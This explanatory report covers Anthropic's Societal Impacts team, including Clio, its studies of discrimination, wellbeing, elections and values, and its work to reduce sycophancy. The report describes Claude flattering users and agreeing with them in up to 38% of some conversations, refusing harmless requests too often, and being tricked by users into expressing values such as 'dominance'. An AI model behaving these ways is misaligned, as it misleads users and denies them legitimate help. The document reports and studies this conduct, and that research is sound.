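# How Anthropic's Societal Impacts team expects its research to do good

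## What does the team do, and how is its research supposed to help?

Anthropic is an American company that develops artificial intelligence. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models that people use as a chatbot and businesses build into their own software. The founders had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left because they thought it was not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026) explains that Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 it was a listed company worth about a trillion dollars.

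Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is a small research group that studies how people use Claude and how it affects them. Its papers have covered topics including jobs, persuasion, discrimination and elections. Nearly every large AI company employs people to prevent direct harms, such as the use of its models for scams or bioweapons, but the team's broader remit is unusual. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), news site The Verge's profile of the team, found no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors.

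The team began with one person, Deep Ganguli. He was research director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI in May 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3. The model's abilities alarmed him, and he saw no sign in the data that progress was slowing. His friend Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and formerly OpenAI's policy director, recruited him to make sure that AI "interacts positively with people", a job that ranged from private conversations to geopolitics. Ganguli worked alone while Anthropic was still purely a research lab. Esin Durmus joined him in February 2023, a month before the company launched Claude, and Alex Tamkin joined soon after. By December 2025, Field counted nine people on the team, in a company of more than 2,000.

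Nine people cannot do much about AI's effects on a society by themselves. To achieve anything on that scale, they have to work through other people, and doing so is most of the difficulty.

### The chain of steps

A theory of change sets out the steps by which an activity is supposed to achieve its aim. The team does not seem to have used the phrase in public about its own work, so the account below is a reconstruction from its members' interviews and Anthropic's published descriptions. The closest to an official version is a sentence in the research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published in May for the Anthropic Institute, the in-house think tank that the team now belongs to. The Institute is meant to study AI's real-world effects from inside a company that builds it, then publish the findings so that governments, outside organisations and the public make better decisions about AI.

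The argument for the team's research starts with Anthropic's access to records of what people ask Claude and what Claude answers, which outsiders don't have. The company made a similar argument in March 2023, when *Core views on AI safety* defended building "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, by arguing that some dangers appear only in such models and some safety methods work only on them. The 2026 agenda extends "the same logic" to research on security, the economy and society.

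The argument fits research on society less well than Anthropic suggests. In 2023 the scarce resource was the model itself, which safety researchers needed to train and alter, and which few organisations could afford to build. For research on society, the scarce resource is usage records. Anthropic could let others study these, within the limits of its users' privacy, and it has run a pilot that gave outside researchers aggregate data on how people use Claude. Its advantage is therefore real, but depends partly on how much it chooses to share. The argument also assumes that conversations with one company's model reveal enough about how AI affects people, including what they do after they close the chat window.

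Next the team has to measure honestly. Ganguli describes his job as finding "inconvenient truths" about AI, the sort that technology companies have reasons not to publicise. To do that, his researchers must be free to choose questions whose answers may embarrass Anthropic. Field learned that executives rarely assign the team its projects, which is fairly encouraging. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote to Ganguli to suggest a study of AI's economic effects, the team was already discussing how to do one. Amodei and the researchers wanted the same study, though, so a question that the leadership preferred to leave alone would be a harder test of the team's freedom.

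Then the findings have to come out, the unwelcome ones included. Ganguli gave Field three reasons for publishing them:

1. Telling the truth is important and the right thing to do.
2. The stakes are high, real people are affected, and the public deserves to know.
3. Candour builds trust in Anthropic among the public and policymakers.

The first two are moral reasons, and they would hold even if nobody acted on the research. Only the third helps explain how the research could bring about change. If a company publishes only good news about its product, readers have little reason to believe it. The good news becomes more credible when the company also publishes bad news, as the team once did when it reported a network of spam bots that Anthropic's automated filters had missed.

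Trust also has a commercial use. Clark told Field, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, that "people tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic had always seen its safety research, and its reporting on the safety of its systems, as a "profit center". This gives the company a selfish reason to let the team speak, which is probably sturdier than goodwill alone but lasts only as long as candour is profitable. Anthropic has to approve the team's work, so the case for the research assumes that the company would still approve a finding that lost it customers or started a quarrel with a government. Ganguli says that the leadership has backed him throughout, but that is evidence only about his findings so far, which may not include one that would really test that support.

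The last step, from publication to better decisions, is the longest, and the team has the least control over it. Officials and citizens have to come across the research and believe a company's account of its own product. To guide rules for AI in general, the findings have to apply, at least roughly, to other companies' models as well as Claude. A lack of evidence also has to be part of what was preventing good policy. Where the obstacle is a conflict of interests or a disagreement about values, better data may change very little.

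The second route is inside the company, where the findings go to the staff who train Claude and to those who run its safeguards, meaning the rules, automated filters and enforcement staff that detect and stop misuse. This route is shorter because the team does not have to persuade outsiders, and a change to Claude can reach its users without new legislation. It does require colleagues with the time and authority to act, and findings specific enough to turn into a change in training or a new rule. Its reach is also narrower, since improving Claude does not directly help people who use another company's model.

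In late 2025 this inner branch was weaker than the team wanted. Most members told Field they would like their research to be used more to improve Anthropic's models and products, and Ganguli was meeting monthly with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, often to look for ways to do that. The Institute's agenda also covers decisions made higher up in the company. In it, Anthropic wrote that the Institute's work will shape the company's own decisions, such as how it releases technology, and will increasingly inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body of trustees with the general power to elect a majority of the board.

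### The case for working inside a company

Most of the team came from universities and nonprofits, where researchers do not need a company's approval for their work. Ganguli makes two main arguments for giving up that independence. At Anthropic, he can study usage data and privileged information that he could not study anywhere else. He can also do what he calls "team science", in which people with different training work on the same problem. He thinks academia tends to spread people with the same training over many problems, and he had trouble getting colleagues at Stanford to do team science.

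Kunal Handa and Saffron Huang were each choosing between graduate school at MIT and a job on Ganguli's team. Ganguli asked them what they hoped to accomplish in a PhD, and by his account they listed the things his team was already working on. He told them that at Anthropic they could do the same work alongside engineers, designers and product managers, while a doctoral student would be on their own. Their main worry was that a university might give them more freedom to publish research that made AI companies look bad. Ganguli replied that so far he had been able to publish such research, even when it exposed something the company needed to fix.

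The argument from team science is the weaker of the two. A well-funded institute outside the industry could also hire engineers and designers, even if Stanford found the practice hard to adopt. Access is much harder to replace, and the case for doing this research inside a company depends entirely on it, but the company that grants the access also has to approve the results. Ganguli answered his recruits' concerns by pointing to a track record, which offers some reassurance but does not bind future management. Field reports that many researchers worried about AI have left the leading companies for policy groups and nonprofits, often because they expected to have more influence from outside.

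### How the stated purpose has changed

Both branches appear in the earliest text, *Core views*, which Anthropic published when the team had two or three members. Its section on societal impacts discusses reducing harmful behaviour in AI systems and giving policymakers and researchers the "insights and tools" to limit harm to society and spread the benefits widely. Anthropic's 2025 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, also covered both. The new hire would turn research into recommendations "for both product and policy", write policy briefs, and help translate findings into product improvements and "policy campaigns".

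In March 2026 Anthropic founded the Anthropic Institute and put Clark in charge. The Institute combined three research teams: Societal Impacts; Economic Research, which tracks AI's effect on jobs and the economy; and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities. Field reported that it opened with about 30 people and that Clark expected the staff to double every year. In its announcement Anthropic promised to report "candidly" on what it was learning, using information that only the builders of frontier systems have. It also said the Institute would listen to workers and communities facing disruption.

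Clark had run Anthropic's public policy work for more than five years when he handed it to Sarah Heck and took over the Institute. Her department advocates positions the company has already settled on, such as export controls and transparency rules. The researchers now work in a different part of the company from the people who argue its case to governments. This should help them look like a source of evidence, although Clark, who leads them, argued that case himself until the month he took over the Institute.

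In May 2026 the team still stated on its page that trustworthy research on topics policymakers care about leads to better policy. *Research*, Anthropic's overview of its research groups, described the team that month as working closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams, and still did in July.

By November, Anthropic had removed the passage about policy, and the new page contains no mention of policymakers. Anthropic says there that the team measures Claude's effect on "how people think, work, and relate to one another" and uses the results to improve the company's models and products. The team still publishes what it learns and supports outside researchers.

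The research pages of the other two teams in Anthropic's Institute still discuss policy, so Anthropic hasn't toned it down everywhere. In November the economics page opened by describing research that helps "policymakers and the public" prepare for change, and a later passage is headed "Producing reliable data to guide policy". The Frontier Red Team's page also has a heading about bridging research and policy. All three teams' pages have a sentence or two of introduction and then two short headed passages. The economists and the red team each gave one passage to policy, while Societal Impacts gave its second to products. Somebody seems to have chosen that emphasis, beyond trimming the text to fit a new layout.

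The most likely explanation is a division of labour, though this is only an inference. The Anthropic Economic Index, a regular report on where people use Claude and for what work, grew out of the Societal Impacts team's research, and by 2026 it was the economists' flagship. Some of the work that officials had the most obvious reason to read therefore moved to the economists. But an earlier version of the economists' page, Anthropic's *Economic Research*, already mentioned helping policymakers in June, when the Societal Impacts page probably did too, so the economists were not taking over a policy role in the autumn that Societal Impacts had just dropped.

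The new wording is also consistent with a real change of priorities. Members of the team had wanted more influence over Claude, and the November page describes a team that has it, or at least one that the company now expects to seek it. But the page is weak evidence of how the team's nine or more researchers spend their time. It doesn't show how many of them work on product changes, whether they still brief officials, or which projects they turned down. The Institute, which the team belongs to, also still has a policy aim. In its agenda, Anthropic assigns the team questions that a regulator might well ask: whether people's critical thinking declines as they defer to AI, how a population's beliefs change when many people use the same few models, and what transparency rules would let outsiders study real-world use.

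## Why did the team turn from testing models to studying real use?

The Institute's questions about critical thinking and shared beliefs are about people, but the team's early papers were mostly about models, since Claude had no public users until March 2023. Ganguli and colleagues' February 2022 paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described the difficulty this created. As developers train bigger models on more data, the average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve that they can plot in advance, but the curve is little help in predicting which abilities a model will gain. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

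People's behaviour adds to the uncertainty. A general-purpose model accepts any text, so its developer can't list beforehand what people will ask or how the model will answer. The smooth curve encourages companies to spend more because they can be fairly sure of getting a better model, but nobody can foresee in detail what that model will do once it is released. Ganguli and his co-authors thought this was an awkward combination. They recommended giving academics more computing power, improving the tools for testing models, and experimenting with new forms of regulation.

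### A test written in advance

The team's main response was the pre-deployment study, which tests how a model behaves on inputs that researchers write, usually before the public uses the model. One example is *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, which Tamkin and colleagues published in December 2023. Claude 2.0 was already public, but they tested it on hypothetical uses to learn how it would treat people if banks, landlords or officials let it make decisions about them.

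The team had a language model write 70 scenarios, each ending in a yes-or-no question where "yes" favored the applicant. They then made a version for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for 135 versions of each scenario and 9,450 in all. For each version, they measured how likely Claude was to answer "yes" and compared that with the likelihood for a 60-year-old white man. Nothing else in the scenario changed, so any consistent gap had to come from the demographic details.

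Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white over the comparison case, and it was less favourable to applicants older than 60. Adding a sentence or two to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal, removed much of the gap. Tamkin and colleagues still advised against treating a good score as permission to use a model for such decisions. They argued that companies should not decide alone whether to allow those uses at all, and that governments and societies should have a say.

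A regulator can learn a lot from a study like this because it shows what causes the model's answers to change, and can do so before any bank has automated its lending. But it does not show whether anyone was using Claude to screen applicants, or what people were using it for instead.

### Clio

That gap mattered more as Claude gained users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Clio* that tests made in advance can "only test for issues we think to look for". Anthropic's records of real conversations could reveal other issues, but people tell Claude private things, and no human team could read millions of messages a day. Some messages would also distress the people reading them, and competitors could learn from whatever the company published.

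The team's solution was Clio, a tool in which Claude does the reading and the researchers see only summaries of what many conversations have in common. (Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.) It works in four steps:

1. **Facets.** A facet is a question that Clio answers about every conversation in a sample, such as what task the user wants done. Claude answers the questions that need judgement. Ordinary software handles simple ones, like the number of turns.
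2. **Clustering.** A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into groups, or clusters.
3. **Descriptions.** Claude reads a sample of the conversations in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. **Hierarchy.** A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them under broader headings. An analyst can start at writing assistance and work down to help with a dark comedy.

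These steps include four layers of privacy protection. Claude has instructions to leave out private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a cluster. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, Claude checks the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information, including anything that would identify a small business or village. Enforcement staff use a version without the size threshold or the final check, so they can trace abuse to particular accounts.

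To test the accuracy of Clio's summaries, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on topics it had chosen beforehand. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That figure probably slightly overstates Clio's accuracy in real use, because real conversations wander from topic to topic while each artificial one starts from a single assigned topic, and because sorting by topic is easier than judging a user's intentions. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so the team could afford to repeat such studies often.

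Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post announcing the tool, reported on a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude's website. Building web and mobile apps made up more than 10% of them, teaching and learning more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. Smaller clusters covered dream interpretation, football matches and crossword hints. People writing in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss elder care. Few people would have thought to write a test for any of this. Officials also need figures like these, which test scores don't provide, to see which kinds of work AI is reaching.

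Tamkin and colleagues called monitoring after release an "essential complement" to testing, because what turns up in real use can suggest new tests and better safeguards. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic tested a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, released it, and then used Clio to look for risks that the tests had missed. Monitoring alone would be a poor way to manage the worst dangers, because it can only detect a harm that has already begun.

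Tamkin and colleagues also described Clio's limits. Clio analyses only conversations, so it can show that many people ask for help with a CV but not whether they get the job. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it could miss a single attempt at something catastrophic, and finding no sign of a behaviour does not prove that it is absent. The published figures covered individual users of one company's product and left out its business customers. Claude can also misread sarcasm or slang when it summarises conversations. The team therefore recommended treating Clio's output as leads that need further checking.

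### From conversations to actions

By early 2026 many customers were using Claude as an agent, a system that acts through software tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. The topic of a conversation reveals little about how closely someone is supervising an agent. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the team applied the same privacy-preserving tool to two new sources, Claude Code and the API. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the team could follow a session from start to finish. In the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, it could see individual tool uses but couldn't reliably link them into sessions.

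The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was steady, without a jump at each new model release, so the team suspected that people were learning to trust the agent with abilities it already had.

People supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. Newer users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic took this to mean that they had stopped checking each step in advance and were watching for trouble instead. It advised policymakers not to require human approval of every action, saying this would "create friction without necessarily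 producing safety benefits".

The evidence that habits changed is good, but it does not fully support the policy advice. The team did not compare how often things went wrong under the two styles of supervision, so it could not tell whether watching is as safe as approving. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Nearly all of the evidence comes from programming, where mistakes are unusually easy to catch by running the code.

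The API data covered more kinds of work and was harder to interpret. In a sample of 998,481 tool uses, Claude judged that 73% had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from tests. They believed that many of the most alarming clusters, such as one about stealing access keys, were security tests run by other people.

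### Asking people directly

Neither study could follow people after they closed the program. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that could ask them what happened next. Researchers give it their goals and edit the questions it plans. It then interviews people in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, adapts its follow-up questions to their answers, and helps analyse the transcripts. The trial covered 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

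The interviews revealed things that chat logs would not contain. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker kept quiet about using it after a colleague said they hated AI. People also described their use as more collaborative than the logs showed. In the interviews, 65% said that AI mainly helped them do a task and 35% that it did the task for them, while in Claude's actual conversations the split was 47% to 49%. People may overestimate how much they contribute, or they may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, in which case the logs are misleading. Anthropic also pointed out that the two samples were of different people, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

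That same month the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so within a week. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the most common hope, at 19%, was to do better and more meaningful work. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked why, they said they wanted more time with their families. Unreliable answers were the most common worry, at 27%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22%. 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted.

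ThePrint, an Indian news site, noted three reasons to interpret that last figure carefully: the interviewees were active Claude users, the interviewer asked about hopes before fears, and the interviewer was itself Anthropic's product. Anthropic acknowledged all three. People who had tried AI and given up on it were unlikely to be included. The Decoder, a technology news site, added that only people with personal accounts could volunteer, which left out those whose employers provided the tool. Eighty thousand interviews are excellent for discovering the range of people's hopes and fears, but much less useful for estimating how common each one is among the public. A larger sample of the same kind would not fix that.

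### Is AI good for the people who use it?

The team asked this question directly in Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again six months later. The survey measured life satisfaction, how deliberately people used AI, and three needs from a psychological theory of human flourishing: a sense of capability, self-knowledge and relationships with others. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reported that 86% said using AI was a deliberate choice and 69% said they could easily go a day without it, though 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit.

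People who used AI more deliberately scored higher on all four measures of wellbeing, but the amount they used it had no clear connection with any of them. Deliberate use was most strongly linked to self-knowledge. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the study, gives a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly. Squaring 0.36 shows that about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge goes along with variation in how deliberately people used AI, assuming a straight-line relationship. The correlation is respectable for a survey of this kind, but far too weak to predict how any one person is doing.

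It also doesn't show what causes the link. Deliberate use might improve self-knowledge, or people who know themselves well might be better at controlling their habits. Something else might also produce both. Older people used AI more deliberately, for example, and if they also tend to know themselves better, age would explain part of the link. The link might also arise because both scores are self-reported, and people who generally feel in control of their lives will probably answer both sets of questions positively. Europa Press reports that Anthropic said the study could not establish whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or a third factor affects both. That is true of any observational study, which records what people do without assigning them to conditions.

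Surveying people twice is of limited help. Average sense of capability was the only measure to show a statistically significant drop, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Huxiu reports that it fell by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24, and that a quarter of them said a skill had got worse, against 7% of those aged 45 and over. This is a good reason to study young adults more closely. But the study had no comparison group of people who weren't using AI, so the researchers could not tell whether young people's sense of capability would have fallen anyway. Fewer than three in ten of the original participants took the second survey, and they may not have been typical.

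An experiment deals with this by assigning people to groups at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and a browser extension blocked 36 of the services. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should start out alike on average in age, temperament and everything else, including things nobody measured.

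The fourteen-day group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, or a tenth of the usual spread between people. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. There was no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing.

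The effect is small, and the evidence for it is decent but not overwhelming. If giving up AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected how lonely they reported feeling. More of the fourteen-day group finished the study (86% against 74%), perhaps because only they could earn an $80 bonus. Uneven dropout reduces the benefit of randomising, although Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for it. About a fifth of those who finished in the fourteen-day group broke the rules, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the true one.

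The two studies covered different products and used different questions, so they do not contradict each other. Claude users' relationships showed no significant change over the six months, but their scores would also have stayed flat if AI had already displaced some of their contact with other people before March and they had kept using it as before. Zhao and colleagues could detect such an effect because they took the AI away.

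If a government were considering a limit on how many hours a day teenagers may use chatbots, the wellbeing study would give it a reason to hesitate, since heavy users were not noticeably worse off. The study couldn't show that a limit would be useless, though, and its youngest age group began at 18, so the government would also have a reason to commission research on younger people. The experiment is better evidence that taking AI away has an effect, but it tested two weeks of near-total abstinence among adults who would accept $40 a week for it, while everyone around them carried on as usual. A permanent limit on a whole age group could work very differently.

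A company is well placed to run experiments closer to the decisions that it and governments face, because it can vary the product itself. In one of a pair of studies with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users to learn how features such as the model's personality affect loneliness and dependence on the chatbot. With Anthropic's access to Claude, the Societal Impacts team could run similar trials on the habits and age groups it has identified in its surveys.

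## Do the findings change Claude and its safeguards?

Trials like that take months, but Anthropic can act on some of the team's findings almost immediately. When Clio finds a group of suspicious accounts, enforcement staff can investigate and remove them without retraining Claude or establishing cause and effect. This kind of work provides the most concrete evidence that the research changes anything inside the company.

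### Finding coordinated abuse

Tamkin and colleagues described three cases. In the first, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, found a coordinated operation and removed it. In the second, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban people for one explicit conversation, but it removed these accounts because they were acting together. In the third, the owners of several busy accounts were reselling access to Claude.

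A filter that checks one conversation at a time could hardly have caught the keyword network. Text-matching software would also have missed some of these operations because of the formats they used. Clio still grouped their conversations together because it sorts by meaning.

The enforcement version of Clio drops two of the four privacy layers so that staff can trace abuse to accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see its results, and some of them may then read the flagged conversations. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically because of a Clio cluster, since a cluster can include innocent people. Enforcement probably could not work without some link to accounts, but this means that Clio's full privacy protections apply only to the research.

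The three cases seem to have had a lasting effect. Field writes that the work led Anthropic to step up its detection of coordinated misuse. Miles McCain, who built Clio, told her that it became an "important part of our safety monitoring stack" after the paper came out. Enforcement staff also used Clio's results to refine their safety measures after Claude became able to operate a computer.

### Checking the filters

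The team also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that flag conversations likely to break the rules. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a random sample of conversations and give each a "concern score" from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly rose and fell together (the correlation was 0.71), and the clusters where they diverged were the useful ones for finding classifier mistakes.

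The classifiers flagged some harmless conversations. They often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because a CV is full of personal details and the classifiers checked for attempts to track people. They also often flagged programmers' questions about security or networks, and Dungeons & Dragons conversations about how much damage a creature could do in combat.

The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid as much as the original. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes without limits.

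These percentages don't show how often people got what they asked for, because Claude may have refused and Anthropic ran other classifiers too. The comparison also treats the concern score as correct, although it is another model's judgment. Tamkin and colleagues found the score reliable in their tests, but the comparison would miss errors that both systems make. They presented the errors they found as something Anthropic could fix, but did not report how the classifiers performed after a fix. The comparison is good evidence that the team can find faults in the safeguards and is willing to publish them, but weaker evidence that the safeguards improved.

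### Two US elections

Elections show how the team's work with the safeguards staff has developed. McCain told Field that before the 2024 US election, the Societal Impacts team built the tools and ran periodic analyses, and the safety team used the results to decide what to prioritise. Claude picked out conversations about US politics and voting, Clio clustered them, and enforcement staff reviewed the clusters. Most of the election activity the enforcement staff removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

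Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up under 0.5% of overall use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Anthropic took about 100 enforcement actions worldwide that year, some of them only warnings. It also changed what Claude told people after France called a snap election that summer, because Claude's training data ended too early to include the new date. Anthropic added the cutoff date to a website banner and to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation. This is a documented product change, but Anthropic didn't need Clio to learn about the election.

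By April 2026, when it published Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company was aiming for Claude to answer political questions accurately and impartially as well as to prevent abuse. It then used Clio to find out what those questions were. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 American conversations on Claude.ai, which EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dates to the week of 21 to 27 September:

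- About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.
- About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting.
- About 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. EconoTimes notes that this was the top of the range Anthropic considered statistically plausible.
- About 0.002% broke the election rules.

In a sample of this size, 0.002% is about five conversations. That is reassuring about ordinary users, but a random sample is a poor way to find a small, organised operation. Finding one would take the more targeted searches that staff ran in 2024.

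Anthropic announced in the same post that Claude would soon give state-specific voting information, using data from the nonprofit Democracy Works, and would look up official results. These features suit a public that mostly wants information. However, the partnership with Democracy Works dates from 2024, so the analysis may have supported an existing plan.

Anthropic's follow-up after the vote, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), reported that about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people still wanted information, but in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data Anthropic had released, also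 found that people sought information more than recommendations, and sought more of it near elections.

Claude's influence probably matters most in judicial races, since many voters know nothing about the candidates. The September figure of 0.01% would have been a poor guide to this, which is a good reason to repeat the analysis close to a vote. Anthropic hopes to use the patterns to learn how to let people reach their own conclusions, and the next big election will test whether it has.

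### From topics to training data

Safeguards can stop a bad conversation, but the findings must be used in Claude's training to change how it behaves in all the others. People had shared their conversations with Claude in private, and in 2024 Anthropic did not train on them by default. This was an obstacle to the obvious method, which would be to train Claude on the conversations in which it did badly.

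Tamkin and colleagues described a way around this in a video interview, which the software developer Simon Willison partly transcribed on his blog. Staff look for clusters where Claude refuses unusually often or where the classifiers often flag conversations. If the requests are harmless, Claude is being too cautious about that topic. Anthropic then hires people to write new examples on the topic, has a model generate more, and trains Claude on both. Staff use users' conversations to identify the topic, but never as training data.

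But invented examples may leave out whatever caused Claude's mistakes in the real conversations, so staff need to look at real use again after the training. The interview described what Anthropic could do with Clio but did not name a model that had become less prone to refuse as a result. Three other projects give a better idea of how much the team's research has changed Claude itself.

### Rules from the public

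The oldest project, Collective Constitutional AI, predates Clio. In March 2023 Saffron Huang, who then ran the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, approached Anthropic with her co-founder. The two organizations asked about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans to deliberate and set rules for how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. According to Field, Anthropic compared the public's rules with its own and made some changes.

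At least one change reached a released model. In the model card for Claude 3, the technical document published with that model in March 2024, Anthropic says the project led it to add a principle that encourages respect for disability rights. One principle is a small result from a thousand people's deliberation, but readers can trace it from the public's input to the released model. Because it came from asking people what they wanted, it does not show that studying how people use Claude can change Claude.

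### Checking Claude's values

Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. To see whether those values appear in practice, Huang, Durmus and colleagues catalogued 3,307 values that Claude expressed in real conversations (*Values in the Wild*, 2025). They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that were subjective enough to involve values, according to Anthropic's accompanying post of the same name.

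Claude mostly expressed the values that Anthropic wanted, such as "epistemic humility". A few rare clusters showed values like "dominance" and "amorality", probably because users had tricked Claude into ignoring its training. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Anthropic could not tell how much of this support was appropriate and how much was sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Claude also did the classifying, which may have biased the results towards values it was trained to have.

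This check on training was fairly encouraging, but Anthropic did not report changing a model because of it. The company wrote that the method "could" help it evaluate training and spot tricks that get around Claude's safeguards. When it published a sequel, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, 15 months later in July 2026, it still described this use as something for the future.

The follow-up study made the method more practical. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and had Claude look for each of them in 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages. They then reduced the results to four scales, such as warmth versus rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, even after they adjusted for the topic, the task and the values that users expressed. Two people asking about the same business plan in different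 languages could therefore come away with different ideas of how good it was. The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Anthropic also did not yet know what caused the differences or which ones it ought to remove, which would make it hard to design a change to training.

### Making Claude less sycophantic

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published in April 2026, goes furthest in linking a finding to a change in Claude. The team sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept the roughly 639,000 from unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found about 38,000, or 6% of the conversations from unique users. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

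Another classifier judged whether Claude was sycophantic, for example by praising an idea more than it deserved or backing down when the user objected. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. The team chose to work on relationships because that topic had many more conversations, and so the largest number of sycophantic ones. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

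Pressure from users seemed to be part of the problem. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The team identified the ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations around them. Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded both against the constitution. Anthropic used this material to train the new models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

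The researchers tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and which users had shared through the feedback button. They gave the new models part of each conversation as if it were their own and had them continue it. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent with what it has already said. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both new models also improved on other subjects.

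The change in released models is documented, but its cause is less certain. Anthropic acknowledged that many things change between models and that it could not say how much the new training data had contributed. To find out, it would have to train two otherwise identical versions, one with the data and one without. The test may also slightly overstate the improvement. The researchers chose conversations in which older models had failed, and a model with different weaknesses could do better on those even if it were just as sycophantic overall.

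The July study of Claude's values found some supporting evidence in ordinary conversations. In that sample, Opus 4.7 was more likely than the other two models to challenge people's assumptions and criticise their work candidly. It was about a third of a standard deviation closer to caution than Opus 4.6 on the scale from deference to caution, a small but noticeable difference. This may have a drawback, since users also commented that Opus 4.7 hedged its answers more than other models.

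### Has the team got what it wanted?

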